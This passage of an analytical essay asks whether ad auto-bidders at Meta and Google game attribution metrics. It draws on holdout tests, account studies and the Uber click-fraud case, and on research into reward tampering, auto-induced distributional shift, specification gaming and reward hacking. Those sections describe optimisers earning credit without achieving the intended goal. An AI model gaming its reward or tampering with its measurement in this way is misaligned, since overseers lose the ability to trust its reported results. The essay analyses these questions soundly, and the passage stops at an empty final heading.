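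Meta's figures for the benefit vary. Jon Loomer Digital's *Meta Announces Incremental Conversions Attribution Setting* relays an early claim that incremental conversions rose by more than 20% on average in tests. AdExchanger attributes a figure of 46% to Meta. Meta's *2026* (2026), a company post about its AI work, reports a 24% gain over standard attribution from the latest model. Susan Li, Meta's chief financial officer, gave the same figure on the January 2026 earnings call and said the setting "optimizes for incremental conversions in real-time".

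The figures may describe different versions of the model and different advertisers. Neither Meta's post nor Li's remarks give the number of campaigns, the margin of error or, most importantly, how Meta counted incremental conversions. If Meta compared random groups with holdouts, the 24% is a measured effect. If it used the setting's own predictions, the 24% shows only that the system raised the number it was set to maximize, and sales might not have changed at all. Meta runs the auctions and the lift tests, so it could easily have compared random groups with holdouts.

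Meta also says the setting reached a "multi-billion-dollar annual run-rate" within seven months. That figure measures how much business passes through the setting, and advertisers may have adopted it because they believed the 24% figure.

If the 24% is a measured effect, it supports the same conclusion as the Yahoo test, though the gain is smaller. A smaller gain is plausible because credited conversions at Meta already indicated fairly well which campaigns worked.

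Outside checks also have weaknesses. Seer Interactive's *We tested Meta's new incremental attribution setting on 1M in ad spend* describes a trial by a marketing agency, which also looked at the campaigns' results in Google Analytics. Google Analytics assigns credit by its own rules, so its figures cannot establish how many sales the ads caused. The agency also has an interest in the outcome, because it manages advertising for clients and presents the setting as a way to reassure them that Meta's results are real.

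### Comparing two objectives on a live platform

An advertiser could run an ordinary A/B test, with one campaign under each setting, and compare the results. The platform can assign users to the two campaigns at random, but its delivery software then chooses which of those users see the ads. Each campaign reaches a different mix of people, which marketing professors Michael Braun and Eric Schwartz call divergent delivery, so a difference in results may come from the audience rather than the ads.

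In a test of two objectives, the difference in audience caused by divergent delivery is part of what the advertiser wants to learn about, although it is a nuisance in a test of two pictures. It still invalidates the usual comparison, because the two audiences would buy at different rates even without the ads.

In an invented example, each setting shows the ad to 10,000 people. Under the standard setting, 5% of them would have bought anyway, and the ad raises this to 5.5%. Under the incremental setting, the ad raises purchases from 1% to 2%. Reports can show 550 buyers for the standard campaign and 200 for the incremental one, but the ads caused only 50 and 100 of those purchases, respectively. An advertiser that chose the campaign with more buyers would choose the one that caused fewer purchases.

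A separate holdout for each setting measures the baseline of the audience that setting reaches. Yahoo's test needed only one group without ads because the researchers counted conversions across whole groups of equal size. Meta's Conversion Lift counts only people for whom the ad entered an auction, and ads with different objectives may enter auctions for different people. A single holdout would then be the wrong comparison for at least one objective.

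Meta's *Lift Study*, a guide for software developers, shows that the tools for such a test exist. In its example, one campaign has 50% of the population in its ad group and 20% in its holdout, while another has 20% and 10%. To estimate incremental conversions, an analyst would multiply the first holdout's conversions by 2.5 and the second's by 2, then subtract each result from the conversions in that campaign's ad group. If the campaigns spent different amounts, the analyst would have to compare incremental conversions per dollar.

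Few advertisers have enough customers to test Meta's claim this way. Suppose the standard setting raises purchases by 5% of the baseline, the median in the earlier Meta experiments, and the incremental setting increases that lift by 24%, to 6.2%. The test then has to detect a difference of 1.2% of the baseline, which takes about 17 times as many people per group as detecting the original 5%. Comparing two lifts, each with its own holdout, doubles the requirement to about 35 times as many.

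### Predicted lift as a new proxy

A bidder that maximises predicted lift will favour people whose lift the model overestimates, so it still doesn't maximise actual lift. A bidder on p favours people with a high baseline for the same reason.

The problem can be much smaller, though. In the invented population used earlier, lift had a standard deviation of 1 percentage point, and someone with a p 5 points above average had an expected lift only about 0.05 points above average. Suppose a poor model predicts lift with an error whose standard deviation is 2 points. Someone with a predicted lift 5 points above average would still have an expected lift about 1 point above average. Predicted lift is therefore about 20 times as good a guide as p, even though it overstates the difference from average fivefold.

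Adding up the predicted lift of the people a bidder chose will therefore overstate what the ads achieved. If Meta's reports use the same predictions that direct its ads, the errors that lead the bidder to choose certain people would also inflate the reported results for those people.

Predicting lift is harder than predicting purchases. Xu and colleagues estimate lift by subtracting the predicted conversion rate without the ad from the predicted rate with it, so small errors in each prediction can become a large error in the difference. In their example, a user converts with probability 4% with the ad and 3% without it, a true lift of 1 point. If each prediction can be off by a tenth of its value, the estimated lift can fall anywhere from 0.3 to 1.7 points. Using one model for both predictions helps to the extent that its errors cancel.

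Lewis and Wong discuss using site visits in place of purchases. This adds another way for the score to differ from the goal, because a bidder could become good at finding people whom ads bring to the site but who never buy.

A model trained on past campaigns can also lose accuracy once its predictions control new ones. Bidders maximizing standard credit chose the past audiences. As the new objective moves spending to other people, the model has to make predictions about cases that were rare in its training data. Even without such a change, the PIE model of Meta's experiments lost accuracy from one year to the next.

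Credited conversions are easier to check than predicted incremental conversions. An advertiser can confirm that a click and a purchase took place, even if the click did not cause the purchase, but has no such record for a predicted incremental conversion. An advertiser using Meta's setting relies on Meta, which sells the ads, both to decide who sees them and to estimate how many sales they caused. The advertiser can check that estimate only by running a separate holdout test.

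## What account records and company behaviour show about deployed bidders

Few advertisers can assign people at random to different bidders, as Yahoo did, and most have only a record of the ads their campaigns bought. Many of the published records concern Performance Max, the Google campaign type that spreads one budget across search, shopping, video and other ads. Its software controls both the bids and where the money is spent, so it could move spending towards brand searches without anyone approving the change.

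### What Performance Max can buy

A Performance Max campaign can bid on searches for the advertiser's own name unless the advertiser prevents it. Google's *Answering Your Top Questions About Performance Max* describes two controls. Negative keywords block particular queries but not misspellings of them, while brand exclusions also block clear misspellings and names in foreign scripts. Performance Max launched in 2021. Google did not announce brand exclusions until February 2023, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Ads Performance Max Adds Brand Exclusions, Page Feeds, Video Creation* (2023).

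Brand exclusions apply only to Google's search, shopping and YouTube search ads, according to Google's *Apply brand exclusions to Performance Max or Search campaigns*. A campaign with no brand searches can still favour likely buyers, for example by showing a display ad to someone who left boots in a cart yesterday.

Google recommends brand exclusions to advertisers who run their brand ads in a separate campaign and don't want to pay for those clicks through Performance Max. It also tells them to check that the exclusions aren't causing them to miss conversions. The conversions credited to Performance Max will usually fall when it loses brand searches, whether or not the company sells less.

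Advertisers can also set a new-customer goal. In the mode Google recommends, the bidder assigns extra value to a first purchase but keeps bidding on existing customers. A stricter mode bids only on new customers. In Google's internal A/B tests, the recommended mode raised the ratio of new customers by 5% and cut the cost of acquiring one by 7%. This is modest evidence that the objective a bidder is given affects which people it reaches.

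A new customer might have bought without the ad, for example if she heard about the shop from a friend and searched for its name. Google may also mistake an old customer for a new one. If the advertiser doesn't upload a customer list, Google can build one from up to 540 days of campaign activity and tracked purchases, according to Google's *How customer lifecycle goals detect customer segments*, so someone who last bought two years ago could count as new.

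### What the reports disclose

Google originally told advertisers little about where Performance Max spent their money. It has since added a report of clicks, conversions and costs for each channel, and lists of the queries on which ads appeared. PPC Land reported that by July 2026 Google was letting some advertisers switch off display ads and partner search sites. The channel report's total for search does not separate brand searches from other searches.

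Google warns against judging a channel by its average return, because Performance Max looks for the best return on the next dollar. Suppose search ads have brought 100 conversions for $1,000 and video ads 20 for the same amount, but another $100 would bring 2 conversions from search and 3 from video. The next $100 should go to video, even though video's average return is worse. This reasoning is correct, but if the figures count conversions credited to the ads, it doesn't show how many sales the next $100 will cause.

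Google's best-known figure for Performance Max has the same problem. Google's *Multiply conversions with Performance Max* claims that advertisers outside retail get an average of 27% more conversions or conversion value at a similar cost per action or return on ad spend. The footnote cites only Google data from October and November 2023, without explaining how Google counted the conversions or what it compared them with. The 27% is probably based on credited conversions, as Google's ordinary account figures are.

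Google also offers advertisers an "uplift experiment", which tests the effect of adding Performance Max to their other campaigns. By default, the experiment splits traffic evenly between its two arms, according to Google's *Set up Uplift experiments for Performance Max*. The experiment is better than comparing results before and after a launch, but it can still mislead if it counts only conversions credited to ads.

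Suppose a shop has no brand ads. In the half of the experiment without Performance Max, 100 people search for the shop's name, click the unpaid link and buy, and no ad gets credit. In the other half, 100 similar people click a Performance Max ad and buy. The experiment would show 100 extra conversions, although the shop sold nothing extra. A holdout test that counts all sales would avoid this error. Google offers one, but advertisers must ask an account representative to run it on Performance Max, according to Google's *Comparing lift types*.

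### Studies of many accounts

In the widely cited study *Is Performance Max Cannibalizing Your Search Campaigns?*, Frederick Vallaeys, head of the ad-management software company Optmyzr, examined 503 accounts that its customers ran in February 2025. He looked for cases where Performance Max had shown an ad on a query identical to a keyword in one of the advertiser's Search campaigns, an older campaign type in which the advertiser picks the keywords.

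According to Google's *How Performance Max interacts with other campaigns in your account*, the Search campaign takes priority when one of its keywords exactly matches the query. Otherwise, the ad comes from whichever campaign has the higher Ad Rank, Google's score for placing ads.

Vallaeys found some overlap in 91% of the accounts, but in 56% of individual Search campaigns and 28% of ad groups, the sets of keywords within a campaign. An account with thousands of keywords counts towards the 91% even if it has only one overlap.

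A study by Adalysis, another seller of ad-management software, suggests that overlap is much rarer when measured by how often it happens. *Is Performance Max cannibalizing your Search ads?* (Brad, 2024) covers more than 3,300 campaigns outside retail and about 1.2 million search terms. Performance Max showed ads for existing Search keywords only 2.8% of the time, and many accounts had no overlap at all, according to Search Engine Land. The two studies cover different advertisers, but both results could be true of the same accounts.

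Neither figure measures incrementality. Overlap only shows which of an advertiser's two paid campaigns showed an ad, and the buyer might have come without either campaign. Vallaeys also had no cost or revenue data for individual queries, and his published results don't separate brand keywords from others.

The study allows a weak check on whether Performance Max picks out the likeliest buyers among people who type the same query. If it does, its ads should convert at a higher rate than the Search campaign's ads on that query. The rates were within 10% of each other for about three-quarters of the overlapping keywords. In the rest, the Search campaign had the higher rate about three times as often as Performance Max. But the two campaigns may have used different ads and landing pages, so these results don't rule out that Performance Max favours likelier buyers.

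Smarter Ecommerce's *State of Performance Max 2025* draws on more than 4,000 retail campaigns in over 500 accounts. Its author, Mike Ryan, argues that a campaign set to maximise performance will expand into bestselling products, ads to previous visitors and brand searches, because they all convert well. Ryan is an experienced practitioner, and he describes the drift that theory predicts, but the report doesn't give the share of spending that went to brand searches or existing customers.

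Ads built from a retailer's product list took a median of 90% of Performance Max spending, and that share stayed stable. A product ad can appear on a search for "boots" or for the shop's name, so the share could stay stable even if spending shifted from one kind of search to the other.

The report also found that campaigns with more conversions a month came closer to their targets. The software may learn better with more data, but the pattern could also be chance. Even if the software learns nothing, a campaign with 2 sales a month will stray further from its average, in percentage terms, than one with 60.

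No one appears to have published pooled data on whether the brand share of Performance Max campaigns grows as the software learns. Advertisers could collect such data with tools like Smarter Ecommerce's script, which charts a single account's brand and non-brand traffic over time. To isolate the effect of learning, a study would need to follow many campaigns from launch, keep budgets and targets fixed, and allow for changes in how many people search for each brand.

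### Holdout tests with and without brand searches

Some companies have tested whether a Performance Max campaign causes more sales if it can buy ads on brand searches. Haus, which sells such experiments, summarises its clients' tests in *PMAX Experiments Revealed* (2024). Each test divided the country into three comparable groups of areas. One group had no Performance Max ads, another had a campaign that included brand searches, and the third had a campaign that excluded them.

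Excluding brand searches increased incremental revenue in half of the tests. The average change across tests was a 24% increase, because the gains were larger than the losses. In every test that tracked new customers, it also lowered the cost of acquiring them by 19% to 60%.

Simple arithmetic could produce much of the new-customer result, so it may be weaker evidence than it seems that the bidder neglects new customers. If a campaign spends $200 of its $1,000 on existing customers who type the shop's name, only $800 is left to attract new ones. Dividing the full $1,000 by the number of new customers then gives a higher cost for each, even if the software spends the $800 perfectly.

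Haus doesn't disclose the number of tests, their margins of error or how much each campaign spent. Haus also reports that companies with an average order above $238 got 27% more incremental revenue when they included brand searches. It suggests that without brand conversions, these companies have too few sales for the software to learn from. That is possible, but Haus doesn't explain why it chose $238, and with an unknown number of tests, the difference could be due to chance.

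One client's result points firmly the other way. The cookware company Caraway feared that Google was crediting Performance Max with purchases that would have happened anyway. Haus' *Caraway Maximizes PMax via 3-Cell Incrementality Test* describes a three-week test in 2023 that ran two versions of the campaign, each in a third of US market areas, and left the last third without Performance Max. The researchers measured revenue from Caraway's own sales records, so the result did not depend on which sales Google credited to the campaign.

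Caraway's campaign with brand searches brought in 1.95 times as much incremental revenue as the one without, and 1.75 times as much from new customers. Google's figures overstated the revenue from the campaign with brand searches by 33%, so about three-quarters of the credited revenue was incremental.

The average-cost target may explain this result, because excluding cheap brand sales can also reduce what the bidder spends on people who don't know the company. The campaign with brand searches may therefore have spent more, which would also explain how it brought Caraway more revenue from new customers even though Haus found that excluding brand searches always made new customers cheaper to acquire. Haus doesn't report Caraway's target or spending, so this is a guess.

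These tests show what happens when the advertiser limits what the bidder can buy. They can't show whether the bidder had learned to prefer brand searches, because a campaign might buy just as many of them from the start.

### Other reasons for a high brand share

If half of an advertiser's Performance Max conversions come from brand searches, its own settings could be the cause. When its Search campaign for the brand name runs out of budget at noon or covers only some cities, Performance Max can pick up the remaining searches. Vallaeys did not check how often this happened in his sample.

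Brand clicks are also cheap. *Firms' Reactions to Public Information on Business Practices* (Rao and Simonov, 2018) uses representative prices of 6 cents for a click on a brand search and 80 cents for a click on another search. At those prices, software set to buy as many clicks as possible, with no data on who buys, would buy clicks on brand searches. A high brand share can therefore occur even if the software hasn't learned to find likely buyers.

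Google's interest in selling ads is another possible explanation. Ryan observes that Smart Bidding works best with a large budget and few restrictions, which is also what Google's finance department would want. Each brand click earns Google little, but under an average-cost target, brand clicks can let the advertiser spend more on expensive clicks. So Google would have a reason to include brand searches by default even if its software never learned anything. None of the account studies can distinguish such a choice by Google from a preference the bidder learned.

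Other ads may also create the brand searches. If a YouTube ad leads someone to look up the shop, a click on the shop's search ad may add nothing, but the advertising as a whole still caused the sale. A rising brand share in Performance Max could therefore be a sign that its video ads are working. Google now offers a count of brand searches that follow ads on YouTube and in Demand Gen, a campaign type for YouTube, Gmail and similar places. Search Engine Land reports that Performance Max isn't currently listed as eligible for this metric and that bidders can't use the metric as a goal.

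Paying to show ads to likely customers may also be worthwhile. Ryan has become less worried about ads to people who already know a company, because many of them compare prices and might buy from a rival.

### Managers who follow the reports

Marketing managers also respond to credited sales, but over weeks or months instead of auction by auction. They compare reported returns, move money to the campaign that looks best and set a new target. TikTok's teams did this with figures corrected by experiments, but managers without such corrections direct money toward credited sales, just as the bidder does.

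In Smarter Ecommerce's data, the median target set by advertisers rose from about $4.70 to about $6.00 of credited revenue per dollar spent, and campaigns typically reached 95% to 116% of their target. A campaign with a higher target can buy fewer expensive clicks from people unfamiliar with the brand, so it could shift towards brand searches even if the software's predictions stayed the same. A study of brand share over time would have to rule this out.

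Advertisers also set budgets according to reported results. Performance Max's share of combined spending on it and Google's ordinary shopping campaigns peaked at just under 82% in May 2024, then fell by almost 6 percentage points by early 2025. Kirk Williams, who owns an advertising agency, told Smarter Ecommerce that his agency had moved money out of Performance Max by "simply following the numbers". Managers can therefore move money away from an automated campaign, but by following reported results they will also favour whichever campaign is given the most credit.

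Reporting brand and other searches together makes the whole search budget look better. At Rao and Simonov's prices, the average click costs 80 cents when brand searches are excluded. If brand searches are a fifth of the searches where the ads appear, the average falls to 32 cents, because people click on brand ads much more often. A manager who wants a larger search budget has a reason to present the combined figure.

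Rao and Simonov studied whether managers changed their advertising after eBay's experiment made the news in March 2013. They used daily records of 1,148 companies' brand ads on Bing from October 2011 to May 2015. They compared 395 companies that, like eBay, rarely faced a competitor's ad on searches for their own name with 145 that usually did and so had less reason to copy eBay.

Brand advertising had been growing in both groups. After the news, it kept growing among companies with competitors and levelled off among those without. Rao and Simonov's 11% estimate comes from this gap, nearly all of which is due to companies buying no brand ads rather than slightly fewer. The 11% is therefore measured against what would probably have happened without the news, not against the earlier level of brand advertising in eBay's group.

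The news didn't lead to more testing either. In an average week, about 2% of companies changed their brand advertising sharply enough to provide a rough experiment, and this rate did not rise. Rao and Simonov used 1,081 such changes at 282 companies to estimate the ads' effect. On average, the ads raised a searcher's chance of reaching the company's site by about 3 percentage points, from nearly 80%. Companies whose own records suggested almost no effect were just as likely to be buying brand ads in the last months of the data as companies with larger effects.

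One explanation is that a marketing manager who proves that last year's ads were useless may lose part of next year's budget, even if the result is good news for the company's owners, as eBay's was. Rao and Simonov offer this as a possibility and have no data on what managers knew or wanted. Many of the sharp changes may have been accidents, such as a budget running out, that no one analysed. Most companies also had only one or two such changes, so their individual estimates were noisy, and a manager could reasonably have ignored them.

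### Companies that stopped buying brand ads

eBay is the best-documented company to act on its own results. The Bing records show its brand ads stopping for the 2012 experiment, returning, and then ending in 2013 except for a short period that looks like another test. Rao and Simonov put the saving at more than $50 million a year. That is probably too high, because it is about as much as the press estimate of eBay's spending on all search ads, including those on product names.

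Haus' *A Series of Three Incrementality Tests Prove Brand Search to Be Ineffective* (2024) describes an unnamed company that tested its brand search ads three times. The first two-week test found that the ads added 1%, at a cost the company considered far too high. The company tested again in its busiest season, withholding the ads from 30% of the country, and found no effect. A third test, in new markets where fewer people knew the company, also found none. The company then stopped buying brand ads and moved the money to other advertising.

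The third result is surprising, since search ads usually do more for lesser-known companies. Haus gives no margins of error, and a two-week test can easily miss a small effect. Haus also chooses which clients' stories to publish. AdExchanger describes another Haus client, Newton Baby, which gave up brand search ads after testing all its advertising channels.

Haus doesn't report what happened to the unnamed company's sales after it stopped the ads everywhere. The company no longer had areas with ads to compare against, so it would have struggled to notice a gradual loss of customers to competitors. A company can keep that comparison by leaving the ads on in a few randomly chosen areas.

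## Whether the bidder is exploiting its measurement

To say that an auto-bidder exploits its measurement can mean up to six different things, and the evidence for them is uneven.

| Claim | State of the evidence |
|---|---|
| Credited sales differ from the sales that ads cause | Well supported, though the size of the difference varies |
| The bidder favours the people for whom the two differ most | Predicted by theory, with indirect support |
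| Learning strengthens this preference | Untested |
| The preference changes when the score changes | Supported, mainly by one experiment |
| The bidder alters the tracking record, or people's behaviour, to gain credit | Nothing suggests that it alters the record; effects on people are untested |
| The bidder represents the difference between the score and the goal | Nothing suggests it |

The difference between credited and incremental sales comes from the tracking rule, so it would exist even if a person set every bid. The difference was much larger at TikTok than at Meta, and for some Yahoo advertisers, incremental sales exceeded credited sales.

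Theory predicts that a bidder scored on credit will favour people whose purchases depend little on the ad. No published study directly compares the lift among people a bidder chose with the lift among those it passed over. The Yahoo test comes closest. Its results suggest that the bidder scored on credit missed people who were easier to persuade, but not that it targeted those who were hardest to persuade. The retargeting experiment that raised a retailer's purchases by 12% counts against the extreme claim that such bidders reach only people who would have bought anyway.

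"Exploiting" suggests that the system discovered something, so it matters whether learning strengthens the bidder's preference for brand searches. A chart of brand searches over a campaign's life might not settle this. If the platform has already trained its prediction model on earlier campaigns, a new campaign could favour brand searches from its first auction, and the chart would be flat even though the preference was learned. A better test would give the same budget and target to several bidders whose models had learned from different amounts of data, then run a holdout test on each. If learning makes the problem worse, the bidder trained on the most data should have the most credited sales per dollar and the smallest incremental share of those sales.

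The evidence that the preference depends on the score is better, since Yahoo's two bidders drew on the same population and got different results. But it comes from one experiment with five advertisers, and a simple sorting rule would pass the same test. Sorting people by Δp instead of p also changes their order, even though the sorting rule isn't exploiting anything.

### Changing the record or the buyers

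An agent can get an undeserved score by interfering with how people measure it. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) defines reward tampering as an agent's inappropriate influence on the process that produces its reward. The definition excludes gaming, in which the agent collects unintended reward without interfering with that process.

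An agent can tamper either with the reward function, for instance by editing the program that computes its score, or with the information that the program receives. Everitt and colleagues give a hypothetical example of the second kind, in which a self-driving car finds a bug in its GPS receiver. The bug makes the car appear to be at its destination, so it stops driving.

An auto-bidder's reward function consists of the attribution rule, the conversion window and the list of actions that count as conversions. Stretching the window from 7 days to 90, for example, would be tampering if the bidder did it. Advertisers control these settings, and nothing published suggests that a bidder has changed them. The reward function's input is the record of ads, clicks and purchases. To corrupt that record, the bidder would have to add clicks or purchases that never happened, which it can't do by bidding.

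Buying a click on a brand search turns an uncredited sale into a credited one. Under Everitt and colleagues' definition, this is still gaming rather than tampering. An agent tampers with the information only if it changes how the record relates to the world beyond the range its designers intended, and the tag on the shop's website is meant to record real clicks that lead to real purchases. The problem is the rule that then gives the ad full credit.

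Data-driven attribution is a less clear case because the rule is itself learned. Everitt and colleagues also count it as tampering if an agent improperly influences the feedback that trains its reward function. A bidder's purchases affect which ads appear on customers' paths, so they could affect how the attribution model divides credit. If a bidder buys nearly every brand click, for example, the model will train on few paths without one. That could happen without the bidder learning to cause it, and no published study has examined it.

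A bidder might also get more credit by changing the people it deals with. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies this kind of shift, in which an algorithm's own behaviour changes the data it later receives. Its main example is a news recommender scored on how well it predicts clicks. The recommender can raise its score by improving its predictions or by driving away readers who are hard to predict. Such shifts aren't always bad. An effective collision alarm also changes its own data, because drivers who hear it don't crash.

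In the mildest sense, every auto-bidder causes a shift of this kind, since the ads it buys determine which people its logs record as having seen an ad. A stronger version would change people's habits. Suppose a regular customer who usually reaches a shop through the unpaid link gets used to clicking the sponsored link above it. The bidder then gets credit for all her purchases, and the shop pays 50 cents for each visit that used to be free.

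A bidder can learn such a strategy only if something in its training connects today's bid with next month's credit. Krueger and colleagues say an incentive is present if a behaviour would improve the score. They call the incentive hidden if the learner behaves as if it weren't there, and revealed if the learner would learn the behaviour given enough capacity and training. A bidder that evaluates each auction separately gets no reward for how its bid affects later auctions, so the incentive to change people's habits should stay hidden.

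Experiments by Krueger and colleagues show that a small change in training can reveal a hidden incentive. In one, a program repeatedly plays a prisoner's dilemma against its past self. The designers want it to maximise only its current reward, so it should always defect, but cooperating now would increase its reward in the next round. Simple learning algorithms defected as intended. Krueger and colleagues then trained several learners side by side and regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best. Some of these learners cooperated, although the reward was unchanged. Q-learning, a common reinforcement-learning method, also cooperated in some cases.

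Ordinary product development could act as the outer loop. If engineers try several versions of a bidder for a month and keep the one with the most credited conversions, they select for anything that raises credit over a month, including changes in customers' habits that no single auction rewards. Krueger and colleagues found that an outer loop increased the drift in users' interests in a simulated news service, but they had built the possibility of drift into the simulation. Nobody has published a similar test of an ad bidder.

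One proposed safeguard is to rotate the learners among several copies of the environment so that none benefits later from the changes it has caused. This worked in the simple tests but not in the simulated news service. An ad platform could try it by rotating versions of its bidder among groups of customers.

### Faked clicks in Uber's advertising

People do tamper with tracking records. From 2015, Uber's advertising agency, Fetch, hired outside ad networks, including Phunware, to persuade people to install the Uber app. Phunware sued Uber over unpaid invoices in 2017, and Uber countersued, accusing it of fraud.

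According to Uber, most of the installs credited to Phunware came from click flooding. Reed Smith (2021), the law firm that represented Uber, describes this as reporting more clicks than actually occur. The method exploits last-click credit. If a network reports clicks for many people, some of them will install the app anyway, and the network's false click may be the last one on record.

Uber also accused Phunware of hiding where the ads had run. AdExchanger's *Inside Uber's Fraud Suit Against Phunware* describes alleged scripts that picked an app's name at random from a list and reported it as the place where the ad had appeared. Phunware allegedly fed false app names to TUNE, which assigned credit for Uber's installs. In an October 2016 email, one Phunware employee told another that it was "time to spin some more BS to Uber to keep the lights on".

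No trial established the facts of the case. According to Reed Smith, the court penalized Phunware for destroying evidence by dismissing its claims and entering a default judgment for Uber. The destroyed evidence included the files of an employee who had investigated the fraud. Phunware and its insurers paid Uber $6 million in a settlement in which both sides denied wrongdoing, according to Phunware's *Form 8-K* (2021), a filing with the US financial regulator.

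Uber's complaint against five other networks contains further signs of false clicks. In one network's reports, a flashlight app had 55,430 clicks a day on Uber's ads but only 54,735 daily users, according to AdExchanger's *Is Uber's New Ad Fraud Lawsuit Futile Or Game Changing?* When Uber suspended the campaign in March 2017, installs credited to ads fell, and installs credited to no ad rose by almost as much. The parent company of one network, Taptica, later settled for $1.7 million without any court finding of wrongdoing (Bhunjun, 2020, *Tremor To Pay USD1.7 Million To Settle Uber Lawsuit*).

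The result of Uber's suspension looks much like that of eBay's first brand-search test, in which unpaid clicks replaced nearly all the lost ad clicks, but the clicks at eBay were real. Switching ads off can show that they caused few sales, but it can't distinguish false clicks from real clicks by people who were coming anyway. An investigator has to examine the clicks to tell the difference, for instance by comparing the number of clicks with the number of people who could have made them.

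An auto-bidder could make click fraud more profitable without taking part in it. Installs credited to a network that fakes clicks look cheap, so a bidder scored on credited installs would send that network more money.

### What the bidder represents

If Uber's account is right, some of Phunware's employees knew that the company was taking credit for installs it hadn't caused, and they tried to hide it. A bidder, by contrast, can maximise credited sales using only p, without any information about which sales it caused. If it were trained only on records like the two invented shops' identical logs, it could not learn the difference between credited and incremental sales.

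Real platforms have more data. Google says its attribution model draws on randomized trials, so its systems may well contain some estimate of what ads cause, and an outsider can't rule out that a bidder uses it. But a bidder scored on credited sales would have no reason to use that estimate against the advertiser, because if two people have the same p, price and chance of earning credit, it gains nothing by choosing the one with less lift.

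### Specification gaming and hackable proxies

A bidder can count as gaming its score without representing the goal. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) defines the term as "behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome", which doesn't require the system to understand what its designers wanted. In one of the paper's examples, researchers wanted a simulated robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block over instead, which put its bottom face at the top.

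If an advertiser wants extra sales and the bidder spends the budget on people who would have bought anyway, the bidder's behaviour fits the definition. It fits less well if the advertiser bought the ads to keep a rival off the top of the page, because the advertiser then wanted a different outcome.

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, give a mathematical definition of a related idea. It concerns two ways of scoring an agent, here credited sales and incremental sales, and a set of strategies that the agent could follow. The pair of scores is hackable if there are two strategies, π and π′, for which

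J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′),

where J₁ is the expected total under one score and J₂ the expected total under the other. In other words, one score favours π′ and the other favours π.

In the invented shop, let π be spending $1,000 on new searchers and π′ be spending it on brand searchers. Switching from π to π′ raises credited sales from 30 to 400 and lowers incremental sales from 25 to 8, so the pair of measures is hackable. If a share x of the money goes to brand searchers, the shop gets 30 + 370x credited sales and 25 − 17x incremental sales, so every dollar moved to brand searchers raises credited sales and lowers incremental ones.

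Whether a pair of measures is hackable can depend on the strategies available and on the goal. If only 1,000 brand clicks are for sale, the shop can meet its $10 target by buying those clicks alone, which yields 200 credited sales and 4 incremental ones. It can also add new searchers until the average cost reaches the target, which yields 264 credited sales and 58 incremental ones. Adding the new searchers raises both credited and incremental sales, so that pair is not hackable for these two strategies. But if the goal is profit, at $30 a sale before advertising, the shop loses $380 with brand clicks alone and about $900 with both. Adding the new searchers then raises credited sales but lowers profit, so that pair is hackable.

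Skalse and colleagues prove that few proxies can pass their test. If an agent can vary its strategy a little in every direction, a proxy that isn't constant is unhackable only if it ranks all the strategies exactly as the goal does. Their proof covers simplified decision problems, but a bidder that can divide its budget in any proportion among many groups is in a similar position. If the share of credited sales that is incremental is the same in every group, credited sales pass the test as a proxy. Otherwise, credited sales and incremental sales will usually rank at least two ways of dividing the budget differently.

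An advertiser can't learn much about its own campaign from a test that almost every practical proxy fails. Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict" and point out that a hackable proxy is "far from a guarantee of hacking". An agent might never find the strategies that the two scores rank differently. Specification gaming is something an agent does, and the definition describes only the scores, so evidence about what bidders buy is still necessary.

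### Failure, obedience or a conflict of interest

Some people would call this a real Goodhart failure in a live learning system. Auto-bidders learn from their own results, spend real money and pursue a proxy that diverges from the goal where the proxy is highest. Krakovna and colleagues' examples come mainly from simulations and games, such as a boat that circled to hit the same targets instead of finishing its race. At Yahoo, advertisers lost sales because the bidder pursued the proxy, and their ordinary reports would not have shown the loss.

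The best reply is that a Goodhart effect requires optimization to weaken the link between a proxy and its goal, and nobody has recorded that happening here. Skalse and colleagues illustrate reward hacking with a graph in which the proxy and the goal rise together at first, then the goal drops sharply while the proxy keeps rising. For an ad bidder, this would mean that incremental sales fell over weeks of learning as credited sales rose. The Yahoo test was too short to show this, and even the bidder optimizing for credited sales appeared to add some sales in every campaign. Credited sales may have been a poor proxy from the start, without becoming a worse one as the bidder learned.

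On a second view, the bidder is a predictor and a formula, and both work as intended. Google openly tells advertisers what the software maximises. Xu and colleagues could derive with a few lines of algebra that the bidder would favour likely buyers, and a clerk with the same figures and instructions would buy the same clicks. On this view, "exploiting" is misleading because it suggests that the software searched for and found a loophole its designers had missed.

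However, a bidder that follows its instructions can still be gaming its specification. Krakovna and colleagues blame specification gaming on how people specify the task, not on a flaw in the learning algorithm, and the robot arm that flipped the block was also doing what earned it reward. They add that there is no objective way to separate undesirable solutions from ingenious ones, so the label depends on what the person in charge wanted, and few advertisers want credited sales for their own sake. The argument that the bidder is only following instructions is stronger against the word "exploiting", since the bidder had no loophole to discover.

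A third view is that the companies that run the bidders are to blame. An ad platform can profit from leaving a bad score as it is, whereas *Specification gaming* treats a bad score mainly as a mistake the designer would like to correct. *A Real-World Implementation of Unbiased Lift-based Bidding System* (2022) explains that most ad-buying platforms bid on the probability of a credited action because this maximises what they can charge. The lift bidder at Yahoo cost the platform more and earned it no extra revenue.

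A platform that wanted to switch to lift-based bidding might also find it hard to do so alone, because last-touch credit favours competitors that bid on p. *Display Advertising with Real-Time Bidding (RTB) and Behavioural Targeting* (2016) concludes that lift-based bidding can spread only if advertisers adopt a rule that shares credit among several ads, either for all their campaigns or across the whole market. On this view, the advertiser's main problem is that it lets the seller help choose how the seller's performance is measured, and the bidder's learning is a minor matter.

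This explanation doesn't account for cases where the gap appears without a conflict of interest. eBay's bidding software bought ads for eBay itself, and TikTok was buying ads for its own app. Managers who work for the advertiser often rely on credited sales too. Platforms can also make money from a better measure, as Meta's revenue from its incremental attribution setting suggests. *A Real-World Implementation* describes a lift-based bidder that works under existing billing rules by combining predictions of clicks with predictions of lift, and reports that it had the lowest cost per incremental action.

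Conflicts of interest help explain why a bad score stays in use, but not what a bidder does with it. The second view describes that machinery most accurately, and Krakovna and colleagues' term still applies to the result. It is reasonable to call the result a Goodhart failure if that means only that selecting for the proxy selects badly for the goal, but there is no evidence yet for the stronger meaning, that the system's learning has made matters worse over time.

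### Comparison with language-model agents

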